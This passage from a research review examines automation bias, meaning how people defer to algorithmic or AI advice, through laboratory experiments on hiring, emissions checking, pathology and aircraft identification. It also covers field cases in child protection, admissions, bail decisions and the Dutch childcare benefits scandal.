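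There are good reasons not to rely on this estimate. It leaves out the 31 selections made without opening a file. Whether people opened a file may have depended on which instructions they read, so the remaining groups are no longer strictly random. The analysis also appears to treat each person's two selections as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. When Malin and colleagues adjusted for the number of applicant pages people viewed, the estimate fell to 0.039 and was no longer significant. This would be expected if the warning helped partly by making people look at more pages, but there are too few data to be sure.

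A benefit of a quarter of an applicant would be close to the gap in task 1 of the original analysis, but task 2 showed no benefit. A warning is easy to add, so even a small gain would justify using one. Kupfer and colleagues doubt that information alone is enough. They suggest planting deliberate errors in the software and pointing them out when users miss them, but they did not test this in Graz.

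### Students as stand-ins for recruiters

The two papers draw opposite conclusions about professional recruiters. Kupfer and colleagues expect professionals to be more confident in their own judgement and so to rely less on the system. Malin and colleagues cite research suggesting that experience makes people more prone to status quo bias, and conclude that professionals would be affected even more. Both are guesses based on other studies, because the experiment had too few experienced participants to compare with the rest.

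*Artificial intelligence in human resource management* (Malin, 2025), a set of slides about a doctoral thesis, lists the sample as "93 HR decision-makers". According to the published paper, only ten had a background in human resources, and they were students who had taken seminars or done internships. Real recruiters may also face 250 applications for one job, the average that Malin and colleagues cite for international companies. Opening nearly every file, as most of the students seem to have done, would then take far longer than ten minutes.

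## Experiments that change the work, the advice or the person

The Graz researchers changed only the instructions and the first screen, and neither change clearly improved people's choices. An employer can also ask for a decision before revealing the advice, make the advice harder or easier to reject, allow more time, or put more experienced people in the job. Researchers have tried all of these, though usually one at a time and often with people who do not do the work for a living.

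### Deciding before the advice appears

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If a system's verdict acts as an anchor, one remedy is to have people write down their own answer before they see the verdict.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of judging a case before or after seeing an AI's verdict, in an experiment with 150 lay people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with seven witness statements apiece and rated the likelihood that the defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also gave a verdict, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave its own rating, then saw the AI's verdict and could confirm or change it. The other group confirmed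 or changed the AI's verdict, then gave its own rating.

| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Rated the case first (74 people) | Saw the AI's verdict first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating was right | 66% | 37% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's verdict | 43% | 34% |

The large gap in the top row is between people who had seen no advice and people who had seen wrong advice, so it measures the harm done by the wrong verdict and is weak evidence about the effect of order. The bottom row is a fairer test of order because both groups could see the verdict. The group that rated first did nine points better, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points worse to 25 points better, so a useful benefit is still possible.

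Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong verdict, ten of them in the group that rated first. In that group, 49 people were right before they saw the verdict and 32 afterwards, so at least seven must have moved from the right answer to "medium". Agudo and colleagues count this as a loss of accuracy. Moving to "medium" may also have been sensible, since two of the seven statements in each case were somewhat ambiguous and the system had been right twice before.

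A second experiment used clearer statements and nine cases, three of them with a wrong verdict from the AI. The 260 participants, Spanish speakers from several countries, gave their own ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen a wrong verdict gave ratings nine or ten points closer to the AI's side than people who had not yet seen it. For example, they gave defendants whom the witnesses cleared an average guilt rating of 28 instead of 18. Yet rating before or after seeing the verdict made almost no difference to whether people then confirmed or changed it. In the group that rated first, 31% were right in all three misleading cases, against 30% in the other group. These percentages look low because they count only people who got all three cases right, which someone who gets each case right two times in three will do only about 30% of the time.

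Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice undid the good judgements people had already made. Only the first experiment supports this directly, because in the second people gave their own rating and their final decision on different scales.

Agudo and colleagues describe earlier experiments that gave more support to having people answer before they see the advice. In one, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw the advice first, though they still followed some of it. In another, by Green and Chen, people who predicted a defendant's behaviour both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first. Answering first probably helps a little in some tasks, but it does not reliably prevent automation bias.

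### Seeing a ranking before the applicants

Both groups in the Spanish experiments read the witness statements before they saw the AI's verdict. In many offices, people see a score before they open the file. Langer, König and Busch (2020) came closer to that arrangement in *Changing the means of managerial work*. They asked 122 people in Germany, most of them students, to hire sales managers for an imaginary telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants chose one of six applicants, who introduced themselves in recordings of about a minute. A system graded two applicants A, two B and two C. One group saw the grades before listening, a second saw them after making a first choice, and a third never saw them.

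The grades had no clear effect on how well or how quickly people chose. There was little room for improvement, because people who saw the grades only after choosing still matched them 84% of the time. By the last two rounds, nearly everyone picked an applicant graded A.

Listening to all six recordings would take about six minutes. In the fifth round, people who never saw a grade took an average of 4.6 minutes to decide, and those who saw the grades first took 4.3. Some participants were evidently no longer listening to all the recordings in full, whether or not they saw the software's grades.

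The order did affect how people felt. Those who saw the grades after their first choice were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in doing the task rose from 5.3 to 5.7 on a seven-point scale, while the confidence of people without grades did not change. Langer and colleagues suspect that participants read the grades as feedback on their own performance. If so, a system that made the same mistakes as a recruiter would reassure the recruiter just as much.

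This experiment cannot show over-reliance because the grades were always right. The Spanish experiments included wrong advice but showed it after the evidence, while the German one showed only correct advice, before the evidence. None of these experiments covered the case that should worry an employer most, in which someone sees a wrong score before reading the file. Everyone in Graz worked that way, so there was no other order to compare it with.

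### What it costs to reject the advice

Rejecting advice often takes more work than accepting it. A clerk can accept a suggested figure by pressing one button, but may have to find the right figure and type it in to reject the suggestion.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people in the United States. Each person saw ten tables from company reports. Each table had a figure for greenhouse gas emissions above it that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the person had to say whether the figure was correct. Half the participants also had to enter the correct value when they marked a figure as incorrect. The researchers had made up the wrong figures, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on such tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

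People who had to enter the correct value marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more real errors, as one would expect from people saving effort, but they also raised fewer false alarms. They handled 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% for the others, and accuracy did not differ after adjustment for personal characteristics and time spent.

A gain of two percentage points in accuracy over seven tables is 0.14 more tables judged correctly per person. All of that gain had to come from the three tables with correct figures, since people did worse on the other four. The false-alarm rate must therefore have fallen by more than about 0.14 ÷ 3, or nearly five percentage points, because the drop also had to make up for the additional errors people missed.

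So the extra step made people less likely to object to a value, whether or not it was correct. Perhaps some of them looked for a better value, failed to find one, and concluded that the AI was right. Whether an employer should mind depends on which mistake does more harm. A false alarm on an emissions figure wastes a few minutes, but a missed error ends up in the published data, and catching errors is the reason for paying a reviewer. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving the two jobs to different people, so that those who judge the figures never have to correct them.

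### Attitudes to AI, and errors that few people could see

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance and suggest measuring them when choosing reviewers.

However, the task gave sceptics an advantage because four of the seven figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure without looking would score 57%, and accepting every figure would score 43%. If only one figure in twenty were wrong, as in a system accurate enough to buy, rejecting everything would score 5% and accepting everything 95%. The sceptics also raised more false alarms, which in ordinary use might outweigh the errors they caught. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so people who distrust AI may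 differ in other ways that make them better at reading tables.

Participants missed many errors because they did not know enough to recognise them. They caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. They spent no longer on wrong figures than on correct ones (54 seconds against 55). Their only training was three screens of instructions and two examples, so some of their apparent deference came from lack of knowledge and would not count as automation bias on the strict definition.

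### Answering for the decision

The classic evidence that accountability helps comes from flight simulations. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors caused by trusting the automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Employers and regulators have relied on this idea since, but more recent experiments give it little further support. The responsibility text in Graz had no detectable effect, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

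Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy or the number of errors missed. A bonus rewards the result without requiring anyone to explain their reasoning, so this experiment is at best loosely comparable to the flight simulations. The sum was also small, and nine in ten people would not get it. Still, with nearly 1,400 people in each half, an effect of any practical size should have shown up.

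The German hiring experiment also tested whether people feel less responsible for a decision after seeing a machine's assessment. Participants who saw the machine's grades first rated their responsibility for the final decision at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.7 for those who saw no grades. Langer and colleagues had expected a drop. The decisions had no real consequences, however, and people may claim responsibility more readily in a questionnaire than at work.

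### Mistakes that people notice

Another old idea is to let people see the system fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an automated aid. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen the errors checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, but this did not guarantee that they would catch its next mistake. Manzey and colleagues later found, in the larger group of students described above, that a failure of the aid changed behaviour more than a run of correct advice did.

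The emissions experiment seems to contradict this. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no difference to how they handled the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm opinions about AI or judged each figure on its own.

A simpler explanation is that nobody told participants which figures were wrong. Those who accepted all three bad figures had, as far as they knew, seen the AI be right each time. The process-control trainees, by contrast, learned that the aid had failed.

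The chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues fits this explanation, since an unreliable chatbot lost influence only over people who learned the right answers. It is also the most useful recent test of the explanation, because the chatbot argued for its answers in conversation instead of displaying a score that researchers had written. Reviewers can therefore learn from a system's errors only if someone tells them about the errors, which is easy for planted mistakes but often impossible for real ones. A general caution, such as the Graz warning, is probably a weaker substitute.

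### Time limits and explanations

If people defer to save effort, they should defer more when they are in a hurry. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five online hiring experiments with 1,403 people in total. Participants read 16 two-page CVs and marked each applicant as suitable or unsuitable against a list of criteria. Half of the applicants were suitable. Most participants also saw advice from a prescreening, which was right for 12 of the 16 CVs.

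| Participants and time per CV | Correct decisions without advice | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students, 45 seconds | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| 242 employees in human resources, 45 seconds | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| 328 students, 60 seconds | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| 143 students, no limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |

Time pressure alone does not explain why people followed bad advice. The students with 60 seconds did about 9.5 points worse with wrong advice than with no advice, and those with unlimited time did 10.6 points worse. The two samples took part in separate experiments and the untimed one was small, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect of time.

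The table can also be used to calculate how accurate the advice must be to help overall. In the first experiment, right advice added 4.6 points and wrong advice took away 10.6, so the advice breaks even when it is right in 10.6 ÷ (10.6 + 4.6) of cases, or about 70%. The same calculation gives 79% for the human resources employees. The advice was right 75% of the time, which is close to both figures, so it is no surprise that people with advice did no better overall than people without it in either experiment. The calculation assumes that people would react in the same way to a more reliable system, but they would probably trust it more.

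Cecil and colleagues also tried to make the AI's errors easier to spot. In two experiments, a heatmap coloured the words that had most influenced the AI's recommendation. In a third, with 320 students, bars showed how far the applicant met each criterion. Neither kind of explanation made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, and the bars made people more confident in decisions they took on wrong advice. Participants who followed a wrong recommendation rated its quality about as highly as those who followed a right one, which suggests that most of them did not notice the error.

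Pathologists under time pressure give a slightly different picture. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the tumour-cell experiment further. The experts had made their estimates with AI help two weeks after making them alone, and half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

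Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. At these averages, an expert who started at 40% and received AI advice of 60% would end at 49.6% without the countdown and 50.8% with it. Experts switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one 19 times in each condition. Their final answers in these cases were further from the truth under time pressure (28 points off instead of 19), but with so few cases the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors and may well be chance.

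The reliance formula ignores direction, so an expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then says 35% gets a reliance of 5 ÷ (25 + 5) = 0.17 for moving away from the AI. Experts also rarely give the same number twice. An expert whose first estimate for an image is far too low will probably give a second one closer to the truth, and so closer to a good AI estimate, even without looking at the AI's estimate. No group repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the measured reliance comes from simply estimating again. Hurried estimates vary more, and that alone could raise measured reliance.

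### Professionals

Kupfer and colleagues expected professional recruiters to rely on a dashboard less than students do, while Malin and colleagues expected them to rely on it more. Cecil and colleagues compared human resources employees with students in their first two samples and found that they performed almost equally well. Wrong advice misled both groups to the same extent, and neither clearly favoured the AI over a human colleague who gave the same advice.

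This is evidence against a large professional advantage, though the professionals were not very senior. They were 27 years old on average, with about three years of experience, and only 55% worked in recruitment. Without advice, they and the students both scored 68%, so the task may have required careful reading against a checklist more than professional judgement. A recruiter's experience might help more where the criteria are vague.

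The pathologists provide some evidence in the other direction. Their reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15). The total drop from the lowest group to the highest is 0.18, or nearly four points when the expert and the AI disagree by 20. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI a little less.

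That result comes from 28 people, only two of whom had less than five years' experience. The objection about repeated estimates also applies. If less experienced experts give more erratic numbers, the formula will overstate their reliance on the AI, even if they pay it no more attention. Relying less on the AI was also not necessarily better, because it improved the experts' accuracy on average. An experienced pathologist who ignored it could have lost as much accuracy by rejecting good advice as she gained by rejecting bad advice.

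### Cadets and the effect of training

The most hopeful result on training comes from the West Point experiment, in which cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as young members of the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

They cannot, because the two groups differed in a great many ways besides their training.

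| | Cadets | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Country | United States | Nine countries |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Studying or trained in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Score for knowledge and experience of AI (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The last row matters most. In the practice rounds, people had unlimited time and learned after each aircraft whether they were right. Guessing between friend and enemy would be right 50% of the time, and the public hardly did better than that. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to turn down advice, so the cadets may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they could tell the aircraft apart.

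Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI, and the gap remained. But five practice questions measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably removed just part of the difference. No statistical adjustment can account for whatever leads a person to apply to a military academy and be admitted, or for the year of the survey, because every cadet answered in 2025 and every member of the public in 2022, before chatbots became part of ordinary life. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets finished the survey, so keener cadets may have been more likely to take part.

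This problem affects any comparison between trained and untrained people, including the pathologists and the recruiters, because trained people also differ in how they were selected, how motivated they are and how much they have practised the task. To isolate the effect of training, West Point could randomly choose half of a class to take its AI course before the experiment and the other half to take it afterwards. Both halves would be the same sort of people, tested in the same month, so a difference in how they handled wrong advice would be due to the course.

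Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%), whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, and in the field it might be. In the experiment, though, the researchers varied the label independently of the advice's accuracy, so the label gave the cadets no information about how accurate the advice was. This complicates the claim that training teaches people to trust AI as much as it deserves, because people who have learned to respect testing could be easier to mislead with a supplier's assurance that its product is well tested.

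Trust in AI did not help to predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point data, either. In the emissions experiment, by contrast, people with favourable attitudes missed more errors. The aircraft task measured whether people changed their minds after a first answer, so perhaps attitudes matter less once people have committed themselves. The questions about AI also differed, and the cadets' answers do not fit on a single scale from hostile to favourable. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

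### How good the evidence is for each condition

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Possibly fewer wrong decisions; people feel more satisfied | Weak. Agudo and colleagues found no clear difference in the decisions people made with the advice in view, but earlier experiments found a benefit |
| Having to supply the right answer when rejecting advice | More errors missed, fewer false alarms, about the same accuracy | Moderate. One large randomised experiment on one task |
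| Favourable attitudes to AI | More errors missed | Weak. A correlation, in a task that favoured sceptics, and absent from the West Point data |
| Accountability for decisions | Fewer errors | Weak. Old flight simulations, with no clear effect in Graz |
| Small bonus for accuracy | No detectable effect | Moderate. One large randomised experiment |
| Learning that the system has made mistakes | More checking, and less deference to an unreliable adviser | Moderate. Different tasks agree, as long as people find out about the mistakes |
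| Time pressure | Slightly more weight on the advice, but no more frequent bad switches | Weak. One small experiment with a doubtful measure, and a comparison between separate samples |
| Explanations of the advice | No clear improvement in rejecting wrong advice | Moderate. Three randomised experiments on one hiring task |
| Professional experience | Less reliance among pathologists, no difference among recruiters | Weak and mixed. Nobody can assign experience at random |
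| Military education | Less deference to wrong advice | Weak as evidence about training, since the groups differed in too many other ways |

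## What deployed systems show

The people in most of these experiments had no boss, no queue of other cases and little or no earlier experience with the software. People making real decisions have all three, but studies of them usually lack a known right answer. None of the studies below presented the same advice as coming from a human, so they can't measure a source effect. They can show whether a score changed decisions and, occasionally, whether people caught its mistakes.

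### A risk score in child protection

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of possible abuse than they can look into. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a risk score helps social workers choose which reports to investigate. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in a large Colorado county and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers went through the new reports and sent an investigator to about 30% of the families. For a random half of families, a team member looked up a score from 1 to 20 for each child after someone had read the report aloud. The score predicted how likely the agency was to take the child into foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance, and a score of 20 meant 48%.

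The score mainly summarised the family's past contact with the agency, which workers could look up themselves. It did not take the new report into account. Managers encouraged workers to consult the score but did not require them to, and teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Hospital admissions for injuries fell from about 17 per 100 children to 13, a drop of 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 43% to a rise of 2% (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit that doctors associate with maltreatment into one index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They chose the six kinds before the trial, but not the method of combining them, and a simple count of such visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100). Still, all six kinds became less common. The score probably reduced harm, but the size of the reduction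 is uncertain.

Workers did not follow the score mechanically. They investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, whether or not they could see the score. The law helps explain this, since it requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring families had also had a recent visit, and 30% of children with the top score had one in the previous year.

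Teams with the score carried out the same number of investigations as teams without it, but they chose different families. The children they decided not to visit later had fewer hospital visits for harm than the children left unvisited by the other teams. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children visited by teams with the score, compared with 6% of those visited by the other teams.

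The teams' notes suggest how a score can improve decisions without dictating them. With the score, teams wrote slightly more about siblings, custody, and what was new in the report compared with the family's past. The score may have saved them from piecing together the family's history, leaving more time for the present allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

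The trial is good evidence that professionals can use a score without simply deferring to it, but it tested favourable conditions. The score did not recommend a decision. Workers heard the evidence before seeing the score, knew that it left out the new report, and had to decide unanimously. The trial gives little reason to expect the same result at an agency that shows a red "investigate" label to one tired employee.

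Workers could also have given the score too little weight. Grimon and Mills checked this by looking at top-scoring children whom teams did not visit. When teams had not seen the score, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.1 when teams had seen it. The teams that saw the score seem to have had good reasons for not visiting, so a rule forcing them to investigate every top-scoring child would probably have gained little.

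### When the score on the screen was wrong

Researchers could not count commission errors in the Colorado trial because nobody knew which scores were wrong. A technical fault made such a count possible in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced a similar score, from 1 to 20, for its child-abuse hotline staff in August 2016. The software miscalculated some of its inputs, often by reading entries in a family's record as zero, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

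The score was more binding here than in Colorado. If the predicted risk of foster care was 18 or higher, the system marked the report as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Even so, they investigated only 66% of the marked reports, and 57% of those that would not have been marked if the score had been correct.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

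These figures show that staff did not follow the score blindly, but not how much they may have over-relied on it. Staff investigated 57% of the wrongly marked reports, which is not obviously low given that they investigated about 45% of all reports. Measuring any over-reliance would require comparing that 57% with the share of the same reports staff would have investigated without the mark. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not make this comparison because they could not reproduce the fault for reports from before the launch.

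Staff who never looked at the score would also appear to correct its mistakes, by judging each report on its merits. The staff in this case did not ignore the score altogether. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But they investigated about as large a share of the reports in this group that the faulty system showed with a low score. A low score cannot have prompted the extra investigations of those reports. Staff may have investigated them because the fault mostly erased entries from the calculation, so it affected families with long records, which staff could still see in the files. Part of the rise may also have had nothing to do with the score.

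De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff's access to the records was crucial. The staff had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. People hired after the launch may not be as good at noticing a wrong score, so the evidence from Allegheny may describe only the first generation of users.

### Two equally good scores for the same applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied admissions officers at a selective American university without deliberately showing them false scores, which researchers can't do when real people's futures are at stake. They trained two models to predict admission from past decisions, using the same method but slightly different years of data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to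 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were largely unaffected by which score the officers saw.

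That conclusion is a little too strong, because so few applicants were admitted that the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points. Relative to the starting rate of 4.0%, that is anything from 6% fewer admissions to 27% more, and a 27% better chance would matter a great deal to an applicant. The experiment rules out officers simply admitting whoever scores well, but it could have missed a moderate influence.

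The disagreements were also mostly modest, averaging about two points on the ten-point scale. Officers used the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and no score admitted or rejected anyone by itself. Results were erratic when the gap was larger. For example, a higher score seemed to hurt applicants when the first model rated them three points higher than the second, but to help them when the second rated them four points higher than the first.

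All the officers saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment cannot show whether having a score changed their decisions. The university admitted more of the high-scoring applicants, but that would happen even if officers never looked at the scores, since the models had learned from the same university's earlier decisions. The officers also saw no sign of how uncertain a score was, so the experiment did not test whether displaying uncertainty would make people more careful.

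### Judges who returned to old habits

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in decisions about release before trial. According to The Intercept (2020), a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the reporter.

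This is the opposite of what one would expect if people trusted a system more the longer they used it. One possible explanation is that judges see only some of the system's mistakes. A judge is likely to hear about it when a defendant released on a low score commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a defendant detained on a high score would have behaved well. Judges would then see many cases where a low score was wrong and hardly any where a high score was. This is conjecture, and other things may have changed in Kentucky's courts over those years.

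Virginia judges, who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes, also used them less over time. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac that found higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and the scores did not improve public safety as hoped. *Judging Risk*, which draws on Virginia's sentencing data and a survey of judges, reports that use of the scores varied greatly and that judges were divided about them. Statewide averages can therefore hide the difference between judges who follow the score closely and those who ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude from both states that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

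Kentucky's bail reform set a recommended decision for each level of risk. Lee and colleagues report Alex Albright's finding that judges replaced the recommendation with harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. This resembles selective adherence, and the difference is in the same direction as the small racial difference that Green and Chen found in the laboratory. But De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a further cause in Albright's data, which is that judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. White defendants would therefore have benefited more from the lenient recommendations even if every judge had treated all defendants alike.

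Human discretion can also narrow such gaps. In Allegheny County, another study that Lee and colleagues cite found a 9% gap between the rates at which staff investigated Black and white children, while the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap. In Colorado, the score seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children with low predicted risk, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

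### Workloads, supervisors and blame

Laboratory participants can follow the advice in every case or in none, but an agency with a fixed number of investigators cannot. Allegheny's staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had the score, probably because they lacked the resources to investigate more. Each extra visit to a high-scoring family meant one fewer visit to another family. In such an office, a person may override a high score because no visits are left that day, not because they distrust the software.

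Supervision also affects how workers use the scores. In Colorado, workers faced no consequences for leaving the score unread. In Allegheny, workers had to persuade a supervisor before they could drop a report marked as mandatory. Someone comparing how often workers in the two places followed high scores could easily mistake this difference in rules for a difference in trust in the scores.

The Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier felt safer from blame when a risk score supported their decisions. That protection is strongest when the score is high, because an official who acts on a false warning can point to the score, while one who wrongly dismisses a warning has it on file. If so, we would expect people to defer more to high-risk scores than to low ones. Kentucky fits this prediction, since judges increasingly declined to release people whom the tool rated low-risk. Allegheny partly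 fits it, since staff investigated around 30% of even the lowest-scoring reports.

A study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland, described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, does not fit this pattern. Some of the recommendations contained human errors. Judges tended to follow those that were mistakenly too lenient for a violent offence and to discount those that were mistakenly too harsh. Judges may fear being called unjust as much as being called soft, or they may just notice harsh mistakes more easily. Either way, the direction of the pressure has to be established for each workplace.

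### How often people see the score

Field trials include these pressures, but their design can still distort the result. Most researchers would like to show the score in a random subset of cases, hide it in the rest, and compare the two groups. But a person who sees a score for one case may handle the next one differently. Drug trials avoid this problem because giving a pill to one patient does not change how it affects the next.

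Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, use as their example a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Raji and Liu point out that people like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score half the time may prefer a routine that works without it.

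They offer a simple model of this. The judge follows the score only if it has accompanied more than a certain share of past cases. Suppose the share is 60%:

1. In a trial that shows the score in half of the cases, the judge never reaches 60% and ignores the score throughout.
2. The researchers find no effect and report that the score is harmless, or useless.
3. The court then introduces the score for every case. The judge passes 60% at once and follows it every time.

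Real people don't have such a sharp threshold, but a gradual version of the same tendency would still make a trial understate deference. Two other tendencies in their paper work in the opposite direction, making people less responsive. A judge who sees many high-risk warnings may run out of capacity to act on them, and one who sees many mistakes may lose trust. Raji and Liu support their argument with mathematics and simulations based on the Wisconsin data, which show that the design of a trial could matter but don't measure how much it has mattered in practice.

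A separate problem is that people's behaviour can change as they use a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed such changes. They propose measuring four effects, which a fictional hotline can illustrate.

| Experience of the hotline's staff | Correct decisions out of 100 |
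|---|---|
| Never had the software | 70 |
| Using it for the first time | 80 |
| Using it after a year of daily use | 74 |
| Working without it after a year of daily use | 64 |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 10 decisions. The habituation effect is the change with long use, here a loss of 6, perhaps because staff have stopped checking. Their sum is the global effect of adopting the software, a gain of 4 for the agency. The skilling effect compares staff who lose the software after a year with staff who never had it. Here it is a loss of 6, because the first group is out of practice.

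A short trial at this hotline would show a gain of 10, although the lasting gain is only 4. A long trial that hid the score in random cases could be just as misleading. If seeing the score half the time formed the same habits as always seeing it, the trial would compare 74 with 64 and again show a gain of 10. The comparison group's result would be low because the software had made the staff worse at working without it.

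Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising the decision-makers, with some always having the software, some never having it, some starting at different times and some stopping at different times. On any given day, researchers can then compare new users with people who have never used it, long-term users with new users, and people who have just lost it with people who never had it. Splitting the staff into so many groups leaves fewer people in each, which makes the estimates less precise. A simpler trial with only "always" and "never" groups can estimate the global effect with fewer people, but it can't show whether a disappointing result comes from a poor tool or from habits that formed later.

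In the Colorado trial, the same 170 or so workers handled families with and without scores. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm in each of the first three quarters of the trial and none in the last, probably because children who joined late had little time to end up in hospital. They argue that if workers learned from the score, they would also have made better decisions about families without scores, so the trial would understate the benefit. But if workers instead grew used to having the history summarised and became worse at finding it themselves, the trial would overstate the benefit. The workers said they had not changed their approach, but people rarely notice that kind of change. The trial also cannot show how workers would behave after several years of seeing a score for every family.

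In the admissions experiment, officers saw a score for every applicant, so partial exposure was not a problem. But the experiment covered only one admissions season.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits case is the best-known example of harm from a government algorithm, but it is also among the hardest to learn from. Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare, which the state pays in advance and checks later. In the 2010s, the tax administration wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments of thousands of euros. The case involved a risk model that the administration used for childcare and rent benefits from April 2013 to November 2019.

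Each month, the model gave new and changed applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials manually checked the highest-scoring applications against the legal requirements and decided whether to approve, change or stop the benefit. New applicants waited for their money in the meantime.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, that the administration had broken the law in three ways. It had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and used nationality in its search for organised fraud. The authority judged the last two to be discriminatory because the administration had no objective justification for treating people differently by nationality.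 It also found that the administration could have used a less intrusive indicator. In December 2021, the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

In 2017, the administration told the authority that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In 2019, it admitted that these statements were wrong or incomplete. "We were misled several times," the authority's chairman said, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

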